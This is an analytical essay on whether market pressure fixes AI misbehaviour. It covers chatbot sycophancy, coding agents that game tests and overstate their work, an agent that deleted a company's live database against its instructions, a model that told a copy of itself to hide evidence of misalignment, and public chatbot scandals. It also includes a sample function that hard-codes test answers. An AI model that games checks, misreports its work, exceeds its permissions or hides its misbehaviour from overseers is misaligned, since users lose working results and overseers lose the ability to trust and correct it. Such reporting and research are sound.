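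The two versions are useful to compare because OpenAI released them a month apart. HH was so absurd that users filled social media with screenshots. Complaints reached OpenAI within hours, and it withdrew HH in about four days. GG was milder and stayed in use for more than three months after the rollback. During that time, some users came to believe delusions that ChatGPT had encouraged, and some of the resulting deaths and breakdowns led to lawsuits. The signs of trouble with GG emerged more slowly and were harder to interpret. Since March, Altman and others had been getting puzzling emails from delighted people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

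In a post that VentureBeat quoted at the time, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, wrote that people were talking about GPT-4o's sycophancy because the model was "really, really bad at being a sycophant." A more skillful sycophant would have drawn less attention, so a developer that responds only to complaints could simply make the flattery less obvious.

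OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let bad behavior block a launch even when the A/B test looked good. If OpenAI kept the second promise, it could no longer overrule its testers because users liked a model, as it had in April. But Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone else to verify them. OpenAI also still planned to train on user feedback, with more weight on long-term satisfaction, which would help only if people become less satisfied with flattery over time.

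### Whether people prefer flattery

Experiments since then have measured how people respond to sycophantic models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

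The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either affirmed or condemned what they had done. Those who got the flattering version rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again for such questions. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues concluded that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

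That conclusion needs some caution because the experiment's alternative to flattery was rather harsh. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) said they had instructed the less flattering model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Some of the difference may reflect participants' dislike of being condemned more than their liking for praise.

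Including a neutral chatbot makes the comparison fairer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

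So 45% of these people preferred a chatbot that did not flatter them, and a rival could sell them one. They chose after only three exchanges, which does not rule out the optimistic view that people tire of flattery as they get to know it better. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study, in which they assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations about personal matters. The flattered group consistently found the conversations more helpful than the neutral group did, and felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks.

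The flattered group also became slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. If that effect is real, users are unlikely to blame the chatbot for it, because the chatbot seems to understand them better than other people do. The study cannot show whether customers would keep using a flattering chatbot for months, because the participants were paid to come back.

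Some people notice flattery and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users no longer knew which of the model's answers to believe, and that others lost motivation when they learned that their confidence had rested on flattery. But other users valued the validation and used ChatGPT as a kind of therapist.

### Flattery in later models

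Training has not removed flattery from newer models. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, by default and with instructions that made it more objective or more flattering. On three sets of questions, the default version agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for a neutral model. It also gave more positive feedback on a piece of work when the user said they really liked it, in 95% of comparisons, excluding ties.

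Three other measures show how far the instructions changed the model's behavior.

| Version | Accepted the user's assumptions | Took both sides of the same quarrel | Right answers after repeated pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 19% | 82% |
| Default | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| Mildly flattering | 59% | 41% | 45% |
| Strongly flattering | 72% | 63% | 9% |

The four versions scored 53% to 54% on a test of general knowledge in which no user expressed an opinion. A buyer who compared them on such a test would have found almost no difference between them.

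Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, each with one of the versions. Participants rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, against 4.47 for the strongly flattering one. The objective version also scored lower than the default on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). Neither flattering version scored significantly better than the default on any of these three measures. In a second study, 198 people used the versions to improve their own emails, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

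These results suggest that a developer loses approval by making a model more objective and gains none by making it more flattering than it already is. If so, market pressure would discourage another HH but leave the ordinary level of flattery alone. The objective version may have lost approval partly because of its tone, which the instructions changed along with its willingness to disagree. A model that disagreed more graciously might lose less approval, and a developer who worked out how to build one would have a marketable product. Joanne Jang, who led the team responsible for ChatGPT's behavior, seemed to have such a product in mind when she told Reddit users after the rollback that not everyone wants a chatbot that agrees with them, "but they do want one that understands them."

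### The protests over GPT-4o's replacement

In August 2025 customers complained again, this time because GPT-5 flattered them less than GPT-4o had. GPT-5 also pushed back against delusional thinking, and outside experts who compared the two models found it safer. But some users called it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Many of them were not delusional, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that people without AI-related delusions could also become strongly attached to a model.

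OpenAI gave these users much of what they wanted. In mid-October Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues," and that ChatGPT could therefore be friendlier again. Customers could now choose its personality from a list that included "candid" and "friendly." This market solution lets people who dislike flattery avoid it. But most participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the flattering chatbot after trying the alternatives, so a menu may do least for the people most drawn to flattery.

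Users revolted against HH, mostly put up with GG, and protested when GPT-5 flattered them less. These reactions look more like pressure toward a comfortable amount of flattery than punishment of sycophancy as such. The evidence is rough, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in other ways and the people who protest may not be typical. In April, too, the people who complained loudest disliked a model that users in the trial had preferred.

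The opposite view, that the market produced the fault, has better support but can be overstated. Customers did not ask for a model that praised every business plan. OpenAI chose to treat clicks and return visits as signs of quality and decided how much weight to give them. A company under less pressure to grow might have chosen differently. Still, the market did not force OpenAI to launch without a sycophancy test, and after April the company had a good commercial reason to build one.

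Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found evidence of how OpenAI weighed safer behavior against daily use once it had a less flattering model. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four of them said he had written that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The goals in a memo linked to his message included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

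ChatGPT missed a different target, a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI was also losing ground to competitors for other reasons, so the miss does not show that less flattery drove people away. But a company in that position has reason to look again at whatever last brought users in. The Wall Street Journal's December report described another memo, in which Altman called for "better use of user signals." Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took this to mean more training on user feedback, even at the risk of more sycophancy. Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of that training and could now benefit from it.

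## Coding agents that cheat on tests and overstep instructions

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run commands and carry out programming tasks in many steps with little supervision. If market discipline can correct misalignment anywhere, it should do so here, because customers are unhappy when they find out that a program they paid for doesn't work, while users of a flattering chatbot may enjoy the flattery.

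Many buyers of coding agents are professional programmers, who can read and run the code an agent writes. They use the agent every day, so they soon notice recurring faults, and they know which company made it. The person who pays for the agent usually suffers when it fails. Switching is also easy. Cursor, a popular coding tool, offers Anthropic's Claude as well as its own models, so a dissatisfied customer can change models without changing tools.

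But programmers also give agents work that takes longer to check than to request. For that work, even a skilled buyer is much like a car owner who can't easily tell whether a repair was done properly.

### Passing the tests without doing the work

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that counts the days between two dates, and supplies two tests. From January 1 to March 1, 2026 the answer should be 59, and from February 1 to March 1, 2024, a leap year, it should be 29. An agent could write this:

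```
def days_between(start, end):
    if (start, end) == ("2026-01-01", "2026-03-01"):
        return 59
    if (start, end) == ("2024-02-01", "2024-03-01"):
        return 29
    return 30
```

The function passes both tests but is wrong for almost every other pair of dates. This is the simplest form of reward hacking. If a developer's training rewards code only for passing tests, this function earns as much reward as one that works.

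Anyone who reads those six lines will see the trick, but they could easily miss it in a change of 2,000 lines. A developer can make the trick harder by hiding some tests from the model, but the model may then learn to look for them.

### The record since Claude 3.7 Sonnet

After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, programmers complained that it wrote code to fit the tests. Anthropic had acknowledged the problem in the model's system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. When it launched Claude 4 in May, it said the new models were 65% less likely to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them. This is roughly what the commercial argument predicts, that developers will reduce the faults their customers dislike.

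The 65% figure is relative, though. If the old model cheated on 40 of 100 such tasks, the new one would still cheat on 14. The figure also covers only tasks that Anthropic chose and cheating that Anthropic recognized.

Cheating is easier to count on the impossible coding tasks mentioned earlier, because any apparent success must be a cheat. Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on them 35% of the time. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt put the rate for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about 20% when the instructions clearly ruled out cheating. He called this similar to earlier models and somewhat alarming, since he guessed that Anthropic was trying to bring it down. If the two tests are comparable, the rate has fallen, but 20% is still high for a model with clear instructions.

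One programmer who paid for both companies' products found that OpenAI's models had not improved steadily either. In that programmer's experience, GPT-5.2 oversold its work less, GPT-5.3 much more, GPT-5.4 somewhat less and GPT-5.5 more again. OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6, R&D World reported.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested one version of that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.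 In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
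| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks it finds most informative. Only five of the 228 tasks in its collection were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it judged from other evidence that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

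Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* noted that a score of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator who missed the cheating would have published a score about 24 times as high. Most customers can't run hundreds of long tasks themselves and rely partly on published scores when choosing a model, so cheating that an evaluator misses can win customers for the developer.

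The model with the highest detected cheating rate may not be the one that behaves worst in ordinary use. METR thinks the prompts in its test software and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because developers who can catch obvious cheating have a better chance of catching something worse. METR said it would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

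OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but it also said readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Work that is hard to check

In April, Greenblatt complained about more than cheating on tests. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large research projects where agents worked for long periods without him. He found that the agents exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

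In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. The agent's summary described this as an "additive approach." When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

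In another case, several agents had worked separately to improve a numerical score, and Greenblatt asked a model to combine their methods. One method scored well because it blatantly cheated. A careful reader could have worked this out from the model's summary, but the summary gave no clear warning, and Greenblatt wasted time refining the result. On some very hard tasks with no clean automatic grading, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, though he was unsure how far this would apply to other tasks.

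He used other copies of the model as reviewers. They helped, but the first model's write-up sometimes convinced them that it had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told them exactly which kind of cheating to look for. Prompts and checks designed for two related problems resolved about 80% of one and 50% of the other.

Other users describe similar behavior. One programmer wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something and then blamed the failing test on an older fault without checking whether the test had failed before. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, asked Claude to graph a calculation with a band showing its uncertainty. Claude left out one source of uncertainty because including it made the band too wide, then adjusted the curve to look smoother. Schwartz caught this because he knew what the graph should contain, and he decided he had to check every step himself.

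Greenblatt suspects that training is the main cause. When a task is hard to grade, the grader rewards work that looks good, and a model can often make work look good with less effort than doing it well would take. He does not think the models have a secret plan. He acknowledges that his use is unusual and that people who work closely with an agent on ordinary software probably see much less of this behavior. Even so, Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect better. He thinks Anthropic may have tuned its models too closely to its own tests, and that commercial incentives to understate problems may have played a part.

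In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI lab employee accepted most of these observations and said they had made him think such behavior was more common than he had believed, but he disagreed about the overall picture. A few years earlier, many people had feared that models this capable would seek power, undermine their own training or systematically hide their mistakes, and he saw no sign that current models did. He thought they followed bad habits, which are easier to detect and less dangerous than deliberate strategies, and that they generally admitted mistakes when asked. He complained that people treat each new fault as bad news about alignment but don't treat the absence of predicted faults as good news. He said people who suspect that current models are hiding worse behavior should try hard to produce evidence of it.

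That is a good answer to someone who thinks today's agents are plotting, but it doesn't help a customer whose agent reveals that half the work is missing only when asked the right question. Greenblatt agreed with much of the reply, and said he had expected models that cheat this much to be more inclined to cover it up. But he said he had also wrongly expected companies not to release models that obviously reward hack, because he thought the habit would be fairly easy to train away.

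His mistake matters for the commercial argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's customers could see the problem and hated it, so developers had every reason to fix it. More than a year later, it was smaller in some ways but far from gone. Developers may have cared less than the argument assumes, or the problem may have been harder to fix. Either way, demand from skilled customers was not enough to remove it in that time.

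### Whether the cheating moved

Some of the cheating seems to have gone away. Greenblatt thinks brazen reward hacking was probably much worse in earlier models. He also found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often than Opus 4.5, though he credits most of that to the newer model's ability to handle more text at once. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it claimed improvements on many of the behaviors he had described.

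Cheating could become harder for customers to see in two ways. Training might teach models to cheat more subtly, or customers might give better models harder work, so that the same tendency to cheat shows up on tasks that are harder to check. Greenblatt's experience does little to distinguish these explanations. He saw more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he had also started giving his agents tasks that made cheating more likely. His impression that models are improving faster at looking useful than at being useful suggests that they are cheating more subtly, but they usually confess when asked, which is evidence against this. If models are cheating more subtly, a fall in complaints may not mean that they cheat less.

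Greenblatt expects companies to fix the misbehavior they can measure. He gave a 70% chance that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He thought it very likely that similar behavior would persist on work whose quality even experts disagree about. If companies improve their models by collecting better training data for easily verified tasks, other work may hardly benefit. If they find methods that make a model try honestly on every kind of task, that could solve most of the problem, unless the model is deliberately deceiving them.

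Some work also becomes easier to check with time. It may be that nobody can judge a business plan on the day an agent writes it, but six months later people can see whether its predictions came true. A developer could ask customers how the work turned out and train on the answers. That would extend market discipline to some failures that take longer to appear, though only after a long delay.

### When cheating spreads to other behavior

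Customers care about cheating because it gives them bad code. Researchers at Anthropic found that learning to cheat can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models and where those cheats were possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also pretended to be better aligned than it was, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and tried to sabotage software when working as a coding agent, though they had not trained it to do any of these things.

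The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training using chat-style conversations. Afterward, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A company that judged the training by the model's conversations would have thought the problem was solved. This is direct evidence that fixing visible faults can leave hidden ones in place, at least when developers check in only one setting.

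Three other remedies worked better. One was to stop the model from learning to cheat at all, which is also what customers want. Another was to include more varied situations in the safety training. The third was inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, so customers would still have their original complaint, but the cheating no longer spread into general misbehavior.

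A separate study, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), found the same pattern. Models became clearly more misaligned at about the time they learned to reward hack, while models that never learned to hack did not. With inoculation prompts, the cheating models scored about as well on alignment as those that never cheated. The researchers also tried to get the same benefit by training a model on synthetic documents written to convince it that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even when the researchers argued against it. But the belief did not prevent the wider misalignment, so a model's stated beliefs about cheating may be a poor guide to how learning to cheat affects it.

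These experiments show that the spread can happen, which gives developers a reason to prevent cheating even where no customer would notice. They do not show how much it has happened in products on sale. MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately taught their model how to cheat, and Greenblatt's impression is that habits learned in training have stayed narrower than he expected.

### The deletion at PocketOS

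Agents also take actions nobody asked for. Some have deleted files, and in 2026 some broke into other companies' systems during tests. One of the most public cases affected PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, on April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database).

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system that programmers use for testing. When a login failed, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a password that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and Railway's system deleted it in nine seconds, along with the backups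 that PocketOS could see.

PocketOS had instructed the agent not to guess, and Cursor had instructed it not to run destructive commands unless requested. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild their reservations from payment histories and emails.

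This was a promising case for market discipline because the harm was immediate and severe, the victim knew which products were involved, and his post spread quickly. Within days, Railway had recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions could be undone for 48 hours. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab admitted that the process for creating passwords made it too easy to create one with excessive powers, and said the company would review it.

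Railway had a warning eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, when another customer lost a live database through the same command. That customer had deleted the wrong volume himself, according to *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum. In a related thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told him that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and pointed him to the documentation. Railway addressed the weakness with a redesign only after PocketOS's furious founder publicized it.

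The redesign made the agent's mistake less damaging but did not address its tendency to look for a password and use it. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Three companies' products had contributed, but Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the model's share of the blame for a later article. Because the blame was divided, Anthropic had less reason to respond than if it had been Crane's only supplier.

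Railway's undo period is still valuable because it protects customers from every careless agent, whoever made it, and from careless people too. Crane himself argued that written instructions to a model cannot be the only safeguard. But an undo period only works for actions that can be reversed, so it can't help after an agent sends out confidential files.

### Counting incidents on X

The PocketOS case became famous. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to count similar cases. For *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), they collected about 3.4 million X posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI together with some sign of trouble. An AI model picked out 183,420 that might describe real misbehavior. A stronger model scored those from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept the 895 that scored 5 or higher. After they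 merged reports of the same event, 698 incidents remained.

The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but it also counts related behavior that is only covert or only misaligned. Most of the 698 incidents were fairly weak evidence of anything sinister. The study gave 516 of them the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor behavior or some doubt about credibility. Only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In that one case, the maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an AI agent, which then published a blog post attacking him. The columnist Satyen Bordoloi objected that the report relied more on its language than on its data.

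The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about AI misbehavior does not explain the whole increase. Greater use of agents might explain it, but the study has no figure for total use. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, incidents could have risen this much without the agents getting any worse.

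The sample is also far from random, since it covers one website and only posts with an image or a link to a conversation. Screenshots can be fake, and some users may have mistaken an ordinary error for deceit, though the researchers told the scoring model to be conservative. On 52 posts that two experts also scored, the model agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with each other.

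For market discipline, the study's most important limit is that it only covers incidents that somebody noticed and cared enough to post about. It is useful for tracking the kind of failure that already reaches developers as complaints. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention a failure at the coding service Replit, which drew wide attention on X and forced the company to update its agent.

### Whether customers left

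There is little good evidence that cheating has made many customers switch suppliers. The programmer who compared the GPT models also found the problem worse in Claude, and gave it as the main reason for moving from Claude's Max subscription to the cheaper Pro one. That downgrade is market discipline, but it came from one customer, who kept paying Anthropic.

Greenblatt kept using Claude and built elaborate checks around it. Some people had told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversold its work less but was also less competent at loosely defined tasks. A customer choosing between such products has to weigh both honesty and ability. Crane had chosen Opus 4.6 because he considered it the best model on the market, so he had no obviously better one to switch to. He also stayed with Railway and, after it recovered his data, offered to help improve its tools.

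A made-up comparison shows why customers might stay with an agent that cheats more. Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks each. Agent A completes 80, fakes 10 and admits failing at 10. Agent B completes 70, fakes 2 and admits failing at 28. Each completed task is worth $50 to the customer. Each faked task costs him $20 if he catches it at once and $200 if it goes into service.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
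|---|---|---|
| Net value if he catches every fake | $3,800 | $3,460 |
| Net value if he catches half the fakes | $2,900 | $3,280 |
| What he believes he got, if he catches half | $4,150 | $3,530 |

If the customer catches every fake, he is right to prefer A, because the extra work it completes is worth more than the trouble its cheating causes. If he catches only half, B is better for him by $380, but he thinks A is better by $620 because he counts the fakes he misses as finished work. He stays with A in both cases, so A's maker can't tell from his loyalty whether he catches all the fakes or only half.

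To separate the effect of cheating on customers' choices from the effects of price and ability, researchers would need to find a model whose rate of cheating changed while its price and other abilities stayed about the same, then check whether customers switched to or from it. The uneven record of the GPT models might offer such a case. Companies whose coding tools sell access to several developers' models are in a good position to look for one, because they can see when a customer changes models and what the agent was doing just before.

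## Public chatbot scandals from Sydney to Grok

Customers who catch a coding agent cheating mostly complain to colleagues or to its maker, so outsiders can't easily tell how many leave. But when a public chatbot insults people or draws something outrageous, the screenshots reach newspapers within days. Outside firms can then measure some of the reaction, such as a fall in the maker's share price or a rise in app deletions.

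Microsoft had a public scandal with its Bing chatbot in 2023, and Google had one with Gemini's image generator in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI had two with its chatbot Grok, in July 2025 and the following winter. In every case the fault was obvious and everyone knew who had made the product.

### How fast the makers reacted

Microsoft opened Bing's chatbot, internally code-named Sydney, to its first testers on February 7, 2023. Its replies could turn hostile or strange in long conversations. It told a user who had identified himself as a journalist that it felt "betrayed and angry" (Prakash, 2023). About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day. Microsoft said long sessions tended to confuse the model (Engadget, *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*). The chatbot also began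 to refuse personal questions, including "How are you?" (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*).

A five-exchange limit ends a conversation before the model goes wrong, even if nobody knows why it does. The limit also makes the product worse, and Microsoft began to relax it after just five days, allowing six exchanges per conversation and 60 a day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* described an online paper trail suggesting that Microsoft knew of the problem in November 2022. If so, the company launched the product anyway and changed it only after the bad publicity.

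Google acted just as quickly and more drastically when users found in February 2024 that Gemini drew people of color in historically implausible roles, such as Nazi-era German soldiers. On February 22, a few weeks after the tool's launch, Google stopped it from drawing people (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The company said it had tuned the tool to show a variety of people but had not allowed for requests where variety was plainly wrong. It did not bring the feature back until late August, with a newer image model.

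Grok answers questions publicly on X, Musk's social network. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI began deleting the posts the same day. On July 12, the company apologized and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users.

xAI was slower the following winter, when X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared in bikinis or lingerie. Grok made tens of thousands of sexualized images of women and girls without their consent, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Musk at first treated the matter as a joke. On January 9, 2026 xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers, Nolan (2026) reported. Only on January 14 did it announce that it had blocked such edits for everyone on X, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok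 From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

### What the scandals cost Microsoft and Google

Bing's chatbot was free and still in limited testing, so nobody had a subscription to cancel. Bing was a small part of Microsoft's business, so even a sharp loss of interest would have been hard to see in the company's revenue or share price. Microsoft mainly risked losing its chance to take search customers from Google, which gave it a reason to protect the chatbot's reputation before the product earned anything.

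Investors did react to Gemini's pictures. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 5.4% of its market value, more than $96 billion, in the days after the pause, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. Most of the loss came the following Monday, when Alphabet's value fell by $80 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet faces 'clear and present danger' of falling short in AI* (2024).

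The image tool could hardly have been worth $80 billion, so if investors were reacting to Gemini at all, they must have been revising their view of something larger. A careful estimate of Gemini's effect would first subtract the rest of the market's movement that day. Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* attributed the fall to fears for Google's search business. One analyst, Ben Reitzes, warned that people might come to see Google as an unreliable source of AI just as search habits were about to change. CMSWire noted that Alphabet's shares had reacted similarly a year earlier, when Google launched Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Investors seem to have been punishing signs that Google was falling behind, and an excellent new product from a rival might have had the same effect.

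The fall still gave Google a strong reason to avoid another public failure, but no special reason to fix the cause. Investors who worry that a company looks incompetent will be satisfied when the public failures stop, even if the cause remains.

Customers did not stay away from Gemini. Its share of US daily users among the main chatbot apps rose from 14.7% in January 2025 to 25.2% a year later, according to estimates in Apptopia's monthly briefs, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Google could promote Gemini through Android and its search engine, so the rise is weak evidence about whether users had forgiven the pictures or had ever cared about them.

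### Whether Grok is a counterexample

Grok's customers did not leave in large numbers during either scandal. In its April brief, Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of US daily users grew from 8% in September 2025, two months after the antisemitic posts, to over 15% in February 2026. The share rose from 12% to 15.2% in January, when the sexualized images were in the news worldwide.

Some people may have come for the images, but Grok had already been growing for months. Fortune (2026) put its share at only 1.6% in January 2025. The January rise may simply have continued that trend. Still, the rise indicates that the number of users who left that month did not exceed the number who joined.

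Grok did lose users later. Its share slipped to 13.5% in March, and its US daily users fell by 28.2% between April and the end of June, according to Apptopia's July brief. Other explanations are more plausible than a delayed reaction to the scandal. Grok's users were increasingly using Claude and ChatGPT as well, and the people who left were mostly casual users. xAI had also removed a feature that some of them enjoyed. In August, when xAI released its new model Grok 4.6, daily users rose by 1.9%, the first monthly increase since February.

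Investors did not withdraw either. On January 6, 2026, after the image scandal had become public, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. The investors had probably agreed to most of this before the scandal, and they were betting on Musk and xAI's data centers as much as on Grok's behavior. Advertisers' reactions are harder to judge. Grok's public replies appear on X, where many companies had cut their advertising years earlier for other reasons, so a further cut would have been weak evidence of a reaction to Grok.

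The scandals did not deter the American government from doing business with xAI. Six days after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar ones for Anthropic and Google. The Pentagon had presumably negotiated the contract earlier, and it wanted several suppliers. But in June 2026, months after the image scandal, it was testing xAI's models, among others, as replacements for Claude in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* (2026) lists SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, among the companies with agreements to supply AI for the military's classified networks.

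California's attorney general opened an investigation, and several countries blocked Grok or took other action before xAI announced the January 14 restrictions, according to AFP's *Global pressure forces X to restrict Grok over sexualised deepfake images* (2026). Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) described the restrictions as a rare win for regulators, who had forced xAI to act. Public condemnation surely added to the pressure. Lost sales are a poor explanation for the restrictions, since Grok was gaining users at the time.

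The images had almost every feature that normally helps a market punish a fault. They were public and numerous, they appeared at once, and anyone could trace them to Grok. But the harm was an externality, because the people in the pictures were often not the people using the product. A woman whose photograph was altered by a stranger had no subscription to cancel, and the stranger had received exactly what he asked for.

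xAI's change of January 9 fits this explanation. By restricting image generation to subscribers, it reduced the number of people who could make the pictures but kept the feature for its paying customers. A company that was losing those customers over the images would have had little reason to start there. It could have been trying to make abusers easier to identify, since subscribers leave payment details, but that would not have protected anyone from a subscriber who didn't mind being identified.

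Grok is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently embarrassing chatbot will lose its customers, though its case is consistent with the narrower claim that customers punish faults that hurt them. The July posts embarrassed xAI, which hoped to sell Grok to businesses, and the company started removing them within hours without waiting for a regulator's order.

### The airline that paid for its chatbot's mistake

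Courts can make a company pay even when no customer leaves, but that company may not have built the chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused his claim.

Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts. The tribunal awarded the passenger, Moffatt, about C$800. The decision concerned what the airline owed its passenger and did not require whoever developed the chatbot to pay anything.

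Air Canada could pass the cost on by demanding compensation from its chatbot supplier, or it could switch suppliers. A large company can do this more easily than a single passenger because it handles many complaints and can see patterns in them. Liability for the company that deploys a chatbot can therefore create market pressure on the developer.

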